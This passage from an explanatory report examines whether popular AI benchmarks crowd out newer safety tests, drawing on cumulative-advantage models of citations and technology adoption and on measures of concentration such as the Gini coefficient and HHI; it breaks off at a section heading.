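# Benchmark popularity and the uptake of new AI safety tests

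## What is being claimed about popular benchmarks and new safety tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions (47% chemistry, 43% physics, 10% biology) that experts can answer but other people should not be able to answer by searching the web. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, which is then compared with other models' scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranked GPQA Diamond first among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted in 2025. It was originally meant for experiments on how people can supervise a system whose answers even experts struggle to check.

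A safety test is a benchmark or other repeatable evaluation that measures harmful behaviour, dangerous capability or resistance to misuse. In the simplest design, the evaluator sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and reports the share it refuses. In one such test, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 98% of the requests about self-harm and 81% of those about violence and extremism, according to figures in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). HarmBench, one of the better-known safety tests, adds deliberate attacks on the model and counts how many succeed. About 79% of the benchmarks in the review rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail proportion of this kind.

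A safety test can have the same form as a capability benchmark, but a good result means something different. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, yet Yu and colleagues point out that one might judge it less safe, because it could produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

Researchers run these tests in papers, often to show that a new attack or defence improves on earlier ones. Developers, the organisations that train models, quote scores in launch announcements and in system cards, which report a model's evaluations at release. Outside evaluators test models they did not build. NIST, the US standards institute, used results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, to demonstrate a statistical method. Uptake is the use of a test, in papers or developers' release documents, by people other than its authors.

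### Why a used test is worth more than an unused one

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, nobody can tell whether that is good until they know how other models respond to the same requests. Comparability is the value a score gains when other models are given the same test in the same way. It is the main reason for suspecting that popular tests stay popular, because they come with many scores to compare against, while the first user of a new test has none.

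The condition "in the same way" can be hard to meet. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks covering jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and hallucination (invented facts). The code ran as supplied for only 39% of the benchmarks. Roughly another 29% ran after repairs, usually to mismatched software versions or to file paths that did not exist. If two teams repair the same code differently, they may publish scores under one name from what are in effect two tests. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. Popular tests may therefore attract users partly because their scores seem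 more comparable than they are.

Comparability can also stop being useful when a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the limit and the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the best score the test seems to allow. If scores bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. Its index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, then converts the result R into exp(−R²). The index is 1 when there is no gap and about 0.37 when the gap equals the standard error. In practice it captures only the bunching, since the best score so far stands in for the ceiling. Nearly half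 of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined showed saturation, and older ones did so more often.

Popular benchmarks, at least those that test capabilities, can lose users once models saturate them. Several frontier models now score above 90 on MMLU, an older exam of general knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent frontier reports have cut back on MMLU or dropped it in favour of harder tests such as GPQA Diamond.

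### Where the idea of cumulative advantage comes from

The idea that success leads to more success is much older than AI benchmarks. In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Her colleague Robert K. Merton drew on these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have little lose even that.

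Merton found the Matthew effect chiefly in papers that scientists of unequal reputation write together and in discoveries that two scientists make independently. In both cases, the scientists' work is roughly the same. If two people make the same discovery and only the famous one gets the credit, the quality of the discovery cannot explain the difference. Showing a Matthew effect among benchmarks requires a similar comparison, but it is much harder to find two benchmarks that differ only in fame.

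He did not think the effect was all bad. Scientists cannot read everything (one study he cites estimated that a chemist reads about 0.5% of chemistry articles), and a well-known name on a paper helps a new finding get noticed. The corresponding benefit for benchmarks is that everybody looks at the same few scores.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to papers instead of people. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he wrote that a paper with many citations is more likely to be cited again than a paper with few. Benchmarks resemble Price's papers more than Merton's laureates because what accumulates is use of the benchmark itself, though its authors' fame may well help. Price's mathematical model kept only the first half of the verse, in which success raises the chance of further success. He treated a lack of citations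 as a non-event and saw no reason for it to worsen a paper's prospects.

Cumulative advantage, also known as rich-get-richer or preferential attachment, is a process in which past use raises the chance of further use. It takes use away from newcomers only if the total amount of use is limited. It also need not continue forever. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) described the gaps between haves and have-nots as widening until "countervailing processes" dampen them. Saturation is an obvious candidate for such a process among benchmarks.

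### The claim in four parts

The closest published statement of the claim for AI comes from Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They found the influence of benchmarks concentrated in a few institutions and judged the pattern consistent with preferential attachment. They count shared yardsticks as the benefit. The cost, in their view, is that new ideas and newly found failures may take longer to come to notice. From there it is still some distance to the conclusion that popular tests are keeping good new safety tests out of use. That conclusion needs four things to be true:

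1. Use is concentrated: a few benchmarks receive most of the uses.
2. Past use causes some of the concentration.
3. The same holds for safety tests.
4. Newer and better safety tests lose uses as a result.

Counting how often each benchmark is used can show whether use is concentrated, but the answer depends on which sources are counted. Developers' announcements, for example, share a few popular benchmarks but otherwise report mostly different ones.

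Even extreme concentration would not show that past use had caused it. The popular tests may be better, easier to run, or older, and any of these would produce a lopsided distribution even if nobody cared what others had used. Chu and colleagues name the Matthew effect as one possible explanation for the patterns in their data, but say they report only correlations. Cebrian and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they built in the assumption that popular benchmarks attract more use, so the simulation can illustrate the mechanism but not confirm it.

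Patterns that hold for benchmarks in general may not hold for safety tests. Of the 134 benchmarks that met the inclusion criteria of Cebrian and colleagues, 13 explicitly target fairness or bias and four target toxicity, so any pattern across the whole set mostly reflects other kinds of test. Developers benefit from topping a capability table, whereas a good safety result only reassures people and a bad one can be embarrassing. But a researcher with a new jailbreak needs to compare it with older ones, and a common test is as useful for that as it is anywhere in the field. Past use could therefore have less influence on the choice of safety tests than of other benchmarks in system cards, but just as much in papers.

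The last part of the claim, that newer and better tests are used less as a result, is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the established test. A new test may go unused because its code does not run or because few people have heard of it, and removing the popular test would change neither. "Better" also has to be defined separately from popularity, or the argument is circular. Finally, an old test can gain users every month without taking any from a new one, because the field is growing so fast. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

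### Two kinds of crowding out

Crowding out means that a newer test goes unused because an incumbent, a test already in wide use for a given purpose, takes the place it would otherwise have had. Merton's 1968 paper offers a good analogy in the French Academy, which decided early on to have forty members and so never admitted Descartes, Molière, Rousseau or Proust. Merton calls them occupants of the "41st chair" and attributes their exclusion partly to poor judgement but mostly to the fixed number of seats.

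Readers will look at only so many numbers in a launch announcement, and an evaluation team has only so many hours, but neither limit is as strict as the Academy's fixed number of seats. A developer can add another row to a results table. The safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues managed to run took about two hours each on average, including debugging. Less practised users would need longer, but a well-funded developer would still not have to choose between one test and another. A large evaluation with human testers or long agent tasks could force that choice.

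The phrase also covers two complaints. One is that capability benchmarks take effort and space from safety tests in general. Baack and colleagues recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and none addressed safety. This doesn't show how much safety testing the developers did, because the dataset leaves out model cards, where safety results usually appear.

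The other complaint is that old safety tests take effort and space from new ones. Suppose a team has devised a defence against jailbreaks and has room in its paper for two tests. If every earlier defence has a HarmBench score, the team will want one too, and may leave out a newer test with more realistic attacks. This could happen even while the total amount of safety testing is rising.

The competition between old and new safety tests depends on cumulative advantage among safety tests, but the neglect of safety in announcements does not. A company selling a product would lead with its capabilities even if all benchmarks were equally popular. The two problems also have different remedies. A rule requiring developers to publish safety results would help safety tests compete with capability benchmarks, but if the rule named an existing test, it would give that test an advantage over newer ones.

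### What counts as a use

Claims about how widely a benchmark is used depend on whether use is measured by citations, GitHub stars, runs or published scores. A citation is a mention of the benchmark's paper in another paper, which may report results from the test or may only discuss it as background or criticise it. A star on GitHub, where most research code is hosted, is a bookmark, and the person who leaves it may never run the benchmark. A run is a test of a model, possibly done in private. A published score is the result of a run that someone chose to make public.

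Ideally one would count how often each benchmark is run, but Chu and colleagues note that no central record of runs exists, so they use citations and stars instead. Across their safety benchmarks, citations per day and stars per day are only moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. Compared with 382 other papers on the same topics, the benchmark papers attracted more stars but showed no significant difference in citations. Cebrian and colleagues also warn that promotion and passing fashions can push up stars. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) lists venue, age and the size of the research community among the things that affect citations. It adds that some benchmarks got a repository long after their release, which makes their stars hard to compare.

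Published scores have a different weakness, because developers choose which ones to release. The Indian comparison cited above finds no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and interprets many such gaps as deliberate choices, which may reflect saturation, cost or positioning. Baack and colleagues likewise regard highlighted results as a selection from the tests developers run internally. Counting published scores therefore misses an unknown number of runs, and probably not at random, since developers have the least reason to publish tests on which their models did badly.

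For the argument from comparability, however, published scores matter most. A private run may inform the developer who made it, and a citation can make a test better known, but neither gives the next user a score to compare with. A new safety test could therefore be cited widely, or run before every release at a large laboratory, without becoming more useful for comparison.

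## Predicting reuse from past popularity

Mathematicians and economists have built models of cumulative advantage that predict where the next use will go. The models' predictions of how much a new test will be used differ widely. In one model, a late test that attracts users more strongly than its rivals eventually overtakes them, while in another it will probably never find a second user. Only one of the models below concerns AI benchmarks. The others describe citations, links or technologies, and are useful mainly for showing what the claim about popular tests would imply if it were true.

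### Simon's model

The economist Herbert Simon published the simplest of these rules in 1955. When it is applied to tests, evaluators choose one after another. With probability g, called the entry rate, the next use goes to a test that nobody has used before. Otherwise it goes to an existing test, with a probability proportional to that test's past uses, regardless of its quality, cost or age. A test with 20 uses is therefore twice as likely to get the next one as a test with 10.

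Suppose the field has seen t uses in total and one test has had k of them. That test gets the next use with probability (1 − g) × k/t, so on average its count grows at the rate

dk/dt = (1 − g) k/t.

If the test's own first use was number tᵢ in the sequence, its count starts at 1 at that point, and the solution is

k(t) = (t/tᵢ)^(1 − g).

With an entry rate of 0.1 and 10,000 total uses in the field, the expected number of uses is 100^0.9, or about 63, for a test that entered at use 100. It is 10^0.9, or about 8, for one that entered at use 1,000, and fewer than two for one that entered at use 5,000. In the model, these tests differ only in when they entered.

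The growth formula also shows how uses are distributed across tests. A test has more than k uses if it entered before t × k^(−1/(1 − g)). New tests arrive at a steady rate, so the share that entered early enough is k^(−1/(1 − g)). Differentiating this gives the share with exactly k uses, which falls off as k^(−(1 + 1/(1 − g))). With g = 0.1, the tail exponent is about 2.1. Of the 1,000 or so tests expected after 10,000 uses, around 75 would have more than ten uses and about six would have more than 100. Use can therefore be very uneven even if all the tests are equally good.

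*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2016) found that Simon had overlooked the advantage of the first test, which collects every use until the second arrives. In the example above, the first test expects about 4,100 of the 10,000 uses and the second about 500. The first test is roughly 1/g times larger than the rest of the pattern would suggest, so its lead is very large when the entry rate is low. The paper checked this on research about scale-free networks, a topic that largely began with a single article. That article's lead implied an entry rate of 0.10, close to the 0.11 implied by the distribution of citations among 692 later papers.

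Most fields, including safety testing, had already accumulated some uses before the rule began to apply. Dodds and colleagues also consider this case, and find that a larger stock of earlier uses makes a newcomer less likely to be reused. If researchers had run the existing jailbreak tests 1,000 times before comparability began to guide their choices, the next new test would be in the same position as the one that entered at use 1,000.

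### Why an average is a poor forecast

An expected count of eight uses is a poor predictor of how often any particular test will be used. The chance that a test entering at use tᵢ still has only its first use at time t is about (tᵢ/t)^(1 − g). For the test that entered at use 1,000, this is one in eight. Use counts for the others vary widely around the average. In simulations by Dodds and colleagues, groups with the same place in the order of arrival ended up with very different ranks. From about the tenth arrival on, 95% of the final ranks for each place spanned two orders of magnitude.

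Of all tests, including the newest, a share of 1/(2 − g), or slightly more than half, has only one use. The average wait for a second use is infinite because a few very long waits dominate the average. Once a test has two uses, the expected wait for the next is finite (as long as g is below one half), which is why Dodds and colleagues see such an advantage in starting with two uses.

A lack of outside users after a year is therefore very weak evidence about a safety test's quality. Under Simon's rule, many good tests would have no outside users by chance, even if no particular established test had taken their place.

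### How well the rule describes citations

Price's model of citations, introduced in the previous section, adds a constant r to every paper's count because a paper with no citations could otherwise never get one. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) derived the model's predictions for papers published at different times and compared them with the citation counts of 2,407 papers on the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the most recent tenth 0.08. The model matched this decline closely.

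The fitted value of r was 6.38, which weakens the rule for papers with few citations. A paper with six citations was only about twice as likely to receive the next one as a paper with none. If benchmark use works in the same way, a test's first few users matter less than they do in Simon's model, but a test with 500 uses still has a large advantage over one with 5.

Newman also found no first-mover effect in the literature on adult neural stem cells, apparently because the early papers belonged to a larger existing field. A new jailbreak test may be in a similar position, since other jailbreak tests have been competing for years. A test for a risk that nobody has yet measured has a better chance of being first in its field. Applying any of these formulas therefore requires first deciding which tests compete for the same uses, and that decision can change tᵢ from 1,000 to 1.

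Some later papers on networks did much better than the model predicts. One from 2006 had only 63 citations, but this put it 7.2 standard deviations above the average for papers of its age. Newman took such cases as a hopeful sign that scientists notice good work even when it comes late. Simon's and Price's models cannot produce such cases, because neither includes a paper's content.

### How a later test can overtake

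Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each member of a network a fitness η, a fixed number for how strongly it attracts links at a given level of popularity. The probability that member i gets the next link is

ηᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ.

A young web page with few links can now gain links quickly if its fitness is high. Its link count still grows as a power of time, but the exponent is η/C, where η is the page's fitness and C depends on how fitness is distributed across the network. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 1.255, so the exponent is about 0.48 for a page with fitness 0.6 and 0.72 for one with fitness 0.9.

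The test with the higher exponent must eventually become more popular, but this can take a long time. The model measures time in arrivals. Suppose a test with fitness 0.6 is the 100th to arrive and a test with fitness 0.9 is the 1,000th. Setting their growth formulas equal shows that the newer test catches up at arrival 100,000, when the field is a hundred times as large as when it entered. If the older test had fitness 0.3 instead, the newer one would catch up at about arrival 3,200. A moderately better safety test could therefore remain less popular than an older one for as long as anyone cares about either, even if it would eventually overtake it.

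Higher fitness also does not necessarily mean higher quality. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) calls fitness an empirical parameter for the tendency to attract links, and Bianconi and Barabási attribute the success of web pages to "good content and marketing". A safety test's fitness could depend on easy installation or a well-known laboratory's name, as well as on how well the test measures the harm in question.

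*An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) simulates how popularity, recency and fitness affect which papers get cited. In one version, the simulated authors gave the three factors equal weight. Fitness had the largest effect on citations, while recency helped papers that started with few. This is encouraging for good newcomers, but the simulation assumes that fitness is very unequal, with about 85% of papers in the lowest group. If most safety tests are about equally appealing, fitness will have less effect on which ones are reused.

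Fitness does not guarantee that popularity will be spread more evenly either. In Bianconi and Barabási's *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, the same model has three phases: one favours first movers, one lets the fit get rich, and one lets the winner take all. The 2018 paper links such dominance to a wide spread of fitness. A much better safety test might therefore displace the incumbent and become just as dominant.

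### What happens when incumbents age

A paper's appeal fades as its findings become less novel. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) found that a log-normal curve best describes this long-term decay, meaning that the logarithm of time follows a bell curve. It also found that papers with the same number of citations after five years could have very different long-run totals. Early citation counts are therefore a weak guide to how long a test will stay in use.

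Benchmarks also age through saturation, which depends more on progress in AI than on time. A safety test may saturate for one group of users before another. If the latest commercial models refuse every request in a test, developers learn nothing from running it, but academics may still be able to use it to compare the older open models on which they try out attacks.

One can model ageing by multiplying a test's weight by a factor that falls over time. If a test with 500 uses becomes saturated and loses nine tenths of its weight, it competes like a test with 50 uses. This frees many uses for other tests, but the model still divides them in proportion to past use, so a runner-up with 200 uses gets 100 times as many of them as a newcomer with two. Saturation therefore mainly helps the second most popular test. It helps newcomers most if evaluators actively prefer recent tests, or if a single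 advance in AI makes all the older ones obsolete at once.

### When attraction rises faster than past use

Under the proportional rule, a test's chance of being used next is proportional to k, its number of past uses. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, make the chance proportional to k^α, where α can be any positive number. Setting α = 1 gives the proportional rule. With α = 1.5, a test with ten times as many past uses as its rival is about 32 times as likely to be used next, and a test with a hundred times as many is 1,000 times as likely.

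The results change abruptly at α = 1. Below this value, the most popular site grows so slowly that its share of the links shrinks towards zero. Above it, a single site eventually connects to nearly all the others. If α is greater than 2, the first site has some chance of getting every link.

A steady supply of new tests does not necessarily prevent one test from dominating. In *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model*, Collevecchio, Cotar and LiCalzi (2012) studied a model that adds a new group with some probability at each step, as Simon's does, and otherwise lets existing groups attract members according to a function f(k) of their size. They proved that the outcome depends on whether the sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + … is finite. If it is, and f rises steadily, exactly one group grows without limit. Every other group eventually stops growing, even though new ones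 keep arriving.

The reason is easier to see if we treat each group as growing independently, gaining members at the rate f(k). The average wait for the next member is then 1/f(k), and the sum of these waits is the average time the group would need to become infinitely large. For f(k) = k, the sum is infinite, so no group ever becomes infinitely large and all of them keep growing. For f(k) = k^1.5, the sum is about 2.6, so some group will become infinitely large first, and the others stay at the size they had reached by then.

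Citations seem to follow a less extreme pattern. Krapivsky and colleagues examined 783,339 papers with 6.7 million citations in total, and the most cited paper had 8,904. This is consistent with an exponent of about 0.86, but also with a version of the proportional rule. Either would leave the top paper with far less than all the citations. However, the data combine all of science, and tests for the same purpose could compete more fiercely.

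Comparability could push the exponent in either direction. Scores for 20 models are more useful than scores for two, but the twenty-first score adds less than the third did, which suggests an exponent below 1. But once reviewers start asking for the standard test, the most popular test gains users it would not have attracted through its existing scores alone, which would raise the exponent. The size of α has to be measured, and much of the disagreement about crowding out is about how large it is.

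### How chance can pick the winner

Even under the proportional rule, the outcome depends heavily on chance. *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) describes an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with more of the same colour. If the leading colours gain equally from each draw, their shares eventually settle, but at random levels. If two equal tests start with one use each and no new tests appear, every final split is equally likely. According to *Weighing the "Heaviest" Polya Urn* (2014), the leader among d options ends up with a share of 1/d if the exponent is below 1, and with everything if it is above 1.

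In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explains similar outcomes by what people gain from their choices. He imagines two kinds of people, equal in number, who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind naturally prefers A and the other B, but both gain from choosing what many others have already adopted.

Suppose a person's preference for one technology counts as much as ten previous adopters. As long as neither technology leads by more than ten, everybody chooses the one they prefer, and the lead changes as if by coin tosses. Once A leads by eleven, those who prefer B choose A as well, so nobody chooses B from then on. It takes 11 × 11 = 121 choices on average for one technology to reach a lead of eleven. A and B are equally likely to win, and the order in which people arrive decides which one does. If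 the people who prefer A keep choosing it until B leads by more than 20, A's chance of winning rises to about two in three.

The better technology can lose, because each person compares what A and B offer today without considering how good the loser would have become with as many adopters as the winner. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that standard taxes or subsidies cannot easily undo the result, and that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. For example, a researcher who expects reviewers to ask for HarmBench has a reason to use it, regardless of its current lead.

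In Arthur's model, each person adopts one technology and keeps it, whereas an evaluator can run two tests. Arthur also allows that both technologies may survive if the gains from adoption level off. The benefit of being able to compare models probably does level off, since the first five published scores help readers interpret a new score far more than another five do after fifty. Lock-in therefore seems more likely where a paper has room for only one test than in a system card, where another can always be added.

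### A simulation of benchmark use

Cebrian and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a simulation of benchmarks. At each step a new evaluator arrives and either publishes a new benchmark, with probability g, or uses an existing one. (The paper writes the entry rate as γ.) The probability of choosing benchmark i from the existing ones is

Pᵢ = Aᵢ^α exp(−βOᵢ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ^α exp(−βOⱼ).

Aᵢ is the benchmark's accumulated authority, which stands for its citations, stars and leaderboard entries. Oᵢ is its "over-fit debt", a measure of how worn out it has become through reuse. Both go up by 1 whenever an evaluator chooses the benchmark, while the debt of every other benchmark decays at rate δ. β sets how strongly evaluators avoid worn-out benchmarks.

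The simulation fixes α at 1.5 and δ at 0.1 and runs for 10,000 steps. It varies β from 0 to 0.05 and the entry rate from 0.000001 to 0.002. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure market concentration. The HHI equals 1 if one benchmark has the entire share and 1/n if n benchmarks have equal shares.

When almost no new benchmarks entered, one benchmark came to dominate however large the penalty for overuse. Once the entry rate reached about 0.0001, concentration (measured by the HHI) fell below 0.2 and stayed low for nearly all values of β. Cebrian and colleagues concluded that creating new benchmarks matters much more than penalizing overused ones. If this is right, anyone worried about the dominance of established benchmarks should encourage people to publish more tests.

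These numbers, however, are consistent only if the simulation began with several benchmarks, and the paper's description does not give the starting number. An entry rate of 0.0001 over 10,000 steps adds one new benchmark on average. One incumbent and one newcomer would have an HHI of at least 0.5, while an HHI below 0.2 requires more than five benchmarks, since five equal shares give exactly 0.2.

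Even a large starting stock would not explain the sudden fall. At this entry rate, about 37% of runs (0.9999^10,000) contain no new benchmark. Those runs are the same as runs with no entry, for which the paper reports an HHI near 1. If the simulation always starts from the same stock, the average HHI must therefore be at least about 0.37, whatever the size of that stock. The paper gives the threshold "in our units", so the entry rate in its chart may mean something other than the probability per step. Before relying on the finding, readers can check the public code repository it names to see how the simulation starts and what it counts as a step.

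There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. With β = 0 and α = 1.5, the simulation is a case of the model that Collevecchio and colleagues analysed, in which one group wins despite constant entry. If one benchmark already has 500 uses and there are no others, the odds against a newcomer getting the next use are about 11,000 to 1. Over all later steps, its chance of getting a second use is about 9%. At the highest entry rate in the simulation, about 20 newcomers would appear, most would stay at a single use, and the HHI would stay close to 1.

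Entry reduces concentration under the proportional rule, but only at much higher rates. Let Q be the sum of the squared counts, so that the HHI is Q/t². In Simon's model, Q grows on average by 1 + 2(1 − g)Q/t at each step, where g is the entry rate. Starting from one test, the expected HHI after 10,000 uses is 0.97 for an entry rate of 0.002, 0.86 for 0.01 and 0.21 for 0.1. About one use in ten would therefore have to go to a new test to bring concentration down to the level that Cebrian and colleagues report for one in 10,000.

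The penalty looks strong as written. With β = 0.05, a benchmark that evaluators have used 200 times in a row has a weight of 200^1.5 × e^(−10), or about 0.13. A new benchmark with one use and no debt has a weight of 1 and would probably be chosen next. Later choices depend on whether a debt shrinks by 0.1 or by a tenth of its value at each step, which the description doesn't specify. It is therefore hard to tell from the formula why the penalty made so little difference.

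A lower HHI would offer only limited reassurance to someone launching a test. Concentration can fall because hundreds of new tests are each used once in place of the incumbent, and none of those tests would have any scores to compare.

### What each model predicts for a newcomer

The table is for a new test that enters after the field has had 1,000 uses. The figures for Simon's model are based on an assumed entry rate of 0.1.

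| Model | What attracts the next use | Prospects for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | Past uses, in proportion | About 8 uses by the time the field reaches 10,000; a one in eight chance of still having only its first |
| Price, as fitted to citations by Newman | Past uses plus a constant | Early arrivals keep a large lead, but having no users at first is less of a handicap |
| Fitness (Bianconi and Barabási) | Past uses times fitness | Overtakes less fit incumbents eventually; a modest advantage may need the field to grow a hundredfold |
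| Ageing and saturation | Past uses times a factor that falls over time | Gains when incumbents wear out, though the runner-up gains more unless evaluators favour recent tests |
| Faster than proportional, α = 1.5 (Krapivsky and colleagues) | Past uses to the power 1.5 | About a 6% chance of ever getting a second use if one incumbent has all 1,000 |
| Lock-in (Arthur) | Personal preference plus a gain from past adoption | Excluded once a rival's lead outweighs every preference for the newcomer; can survive if the gains level off |
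| Benchmark simulation (Cebrian and colleagues) | Past uses to the power 1.5, less a penalty for overuse | Very poor without the penalty; with it, dependent on how quickly the incumbent's debt decays |

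## Measuring how concentrated benchmark use is

Most of the models above predict a few heavily used tests and many that hardly anyone uses, so finding that pattern in real data doesn't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ more on whether old tests remain more widely used than new ones, and whether one test ends up with nearly all the use. Counts of benchmark use can help answer both questions, at least for capability benchmarks, but the answers depend heavily on what one counts.

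### Choosing what to count

AIME 2025 is a set of problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. It is a new benchmark that overtook AIME 2024 if each year's problems are counted separately, or an established one that kept its place if the contest is counted as a single benchmark. Baack and colleagues list both years among the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, along with MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro and a translation called MMMLU. Versions of AIME and MMLU therefore take up five of the 15 places.

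Measuring concentration also requires defining a use. If a developer releases six models in a year and reports the same benchmark for each, this could count as six uses or one. Baack and colleagues rank benchmarks by the geometric mean of two counts, √(developers × releases), to keep one prolific developer from dominating the ranking with its preferred benchmarks. A benchmark that one developer highlights in 16 releases scores 4, the same as one that four developers highlight once each.

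The period over which uses are counted matters because older tests have had longer to collect them. Total citations since publication include all the attention a test has ever received. The number of uses in the past year is a better guide to the competition a new test faces, because it shows which tests people still choose.

Finally, measuring concentration requires deciding which tests are rivals. A jailbreak test does not compete with a mathematics exam for a place in a paper. Suppose tests serve ten equally common purposes, and a different test gets all the uses for each purpose. Each test then has a monopoly on its purpose but only 10% of the pooled total. Most published figures pool many purposes, so they could miss strong concentration within one of them.

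### Top shares and the Gini coefficient

Suppose researchers used five jailbreak tests 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 times last year. The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, which is 60% of uses for the most-used test and 80% for the top two combined.

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, takes every test into account. It is 0 if all tests have the same number of uses, and it approaches 1 if a single test out of many has them all. The formula is

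G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (nT),

where xᵢ is the number of uses of test i, n is the number of tests, T is the total number of uses, and the sum includes each pair of tests once. The five tests form ten pairs, whose differences add up to 252. The Gini coefficient is therefore 252 / (5 × 100), or about 0.50.

The table shows how much the result depends on the choices above. It includes the HHI, the sum of the squared shares, for comparison.

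| How the tests are counted | Largest share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests with 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 uses | 60% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus five tests that nobody used | 60% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| The leading test split into three yearly versions with 20 uses each | 20% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| The leading test left out because it serves another purpose | 50% | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Adding unused tests raises the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.75, although nobody's behavior has changed. A registry of every published test will therefore tend to produce a higher Gini coefficient than a list of the tests that developers reported. The HHI and the top share ignore unused tests, so they are better for judging whether one test dominates but worse for measuring how many tests nobody uses.

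Chance also creates inequality when there are few uses. If 100 researchers each picked one of 100 equally good tests at random, about 37 tests would have no users, a few would have three or four, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.52. A coefficient of 0.5 in a small field may therefore reflect only chance, though it can be striking in a field with thousands of uses.

None of these measures detects turnover. A field where one test leads for a decade can have the same Gini coefficient each year as a field where the leading test changes every year. Telling them apart requires data from at least two periods, to check how many of the top ten tests keep their places and what share of uses goes to tests less than a year old.

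### What earlier counts of research papers found

The first studies of concentration examined which datasets researchers used in papers, mostly before chatbots. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined dataset reuse across many AI tasks. They found that a few prominent organisations had introduced a large fraction of the widely used datasets, and that this disparity had grown over time. They also found that researchers increasingly borrowed datasets made for other tasks.

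Natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models and the one closest to language-model safety, was an exception. Its researchers introduced and used new benchmarks for specific tasks more than was usual in other fields. A field can therefore rely on benchmarks without its benchmark use becoming more concentrated.

A year later, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger count, covering 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. It used data from Papers With Code, a public database of benchmark results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time.

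The most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% were used in as many as the rest. If a tenth of the datasets account for half the uses, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.40, and it is higher if uses are uneven within either group.

These figures compare datasets of very different ages. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets whose first recorded results came from 2018, the top 22% of language datasets accounted for half the uses, instead of the top 10%. For vision, it was the top 21%. Much of the most extreme inequality therefore disappears when datasets have had equal time to attract users, though use is still concentrated.

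The database is far from complete. To estimate how much it missed, Ott and colleagues randomly selected 20 datasets and checked 365 of the papers that cited them. Only 14 of these papers reported a new best result. From this, they estimated that the database contained about a third of all such results, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If people are more likely to upload results for well-known benchmarks, the database also exaggerates concentration. Only a small fraction of the citing papers reported any result on the benchmark they cited, which supports the earlier warning about citations.

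In *DataFinder*, Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to identify the datasets used in 17,495 AI papers. They checked 200 of its labels by hand, and 185 were right. In each of the four fields they studied, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. In robotics, nearly half of these papers used KITTI, a dataset of recordings from a car. The median age of a dataset at the time of use was 5.6 years.

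Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that researchers might overlook less cited datasets that would suit them better. Their counts are consistent with this but do not show it, because a paper that uses a popular dataset may also use an obscure one. The counts do show that standard datasets could remain in use in research papers for years.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

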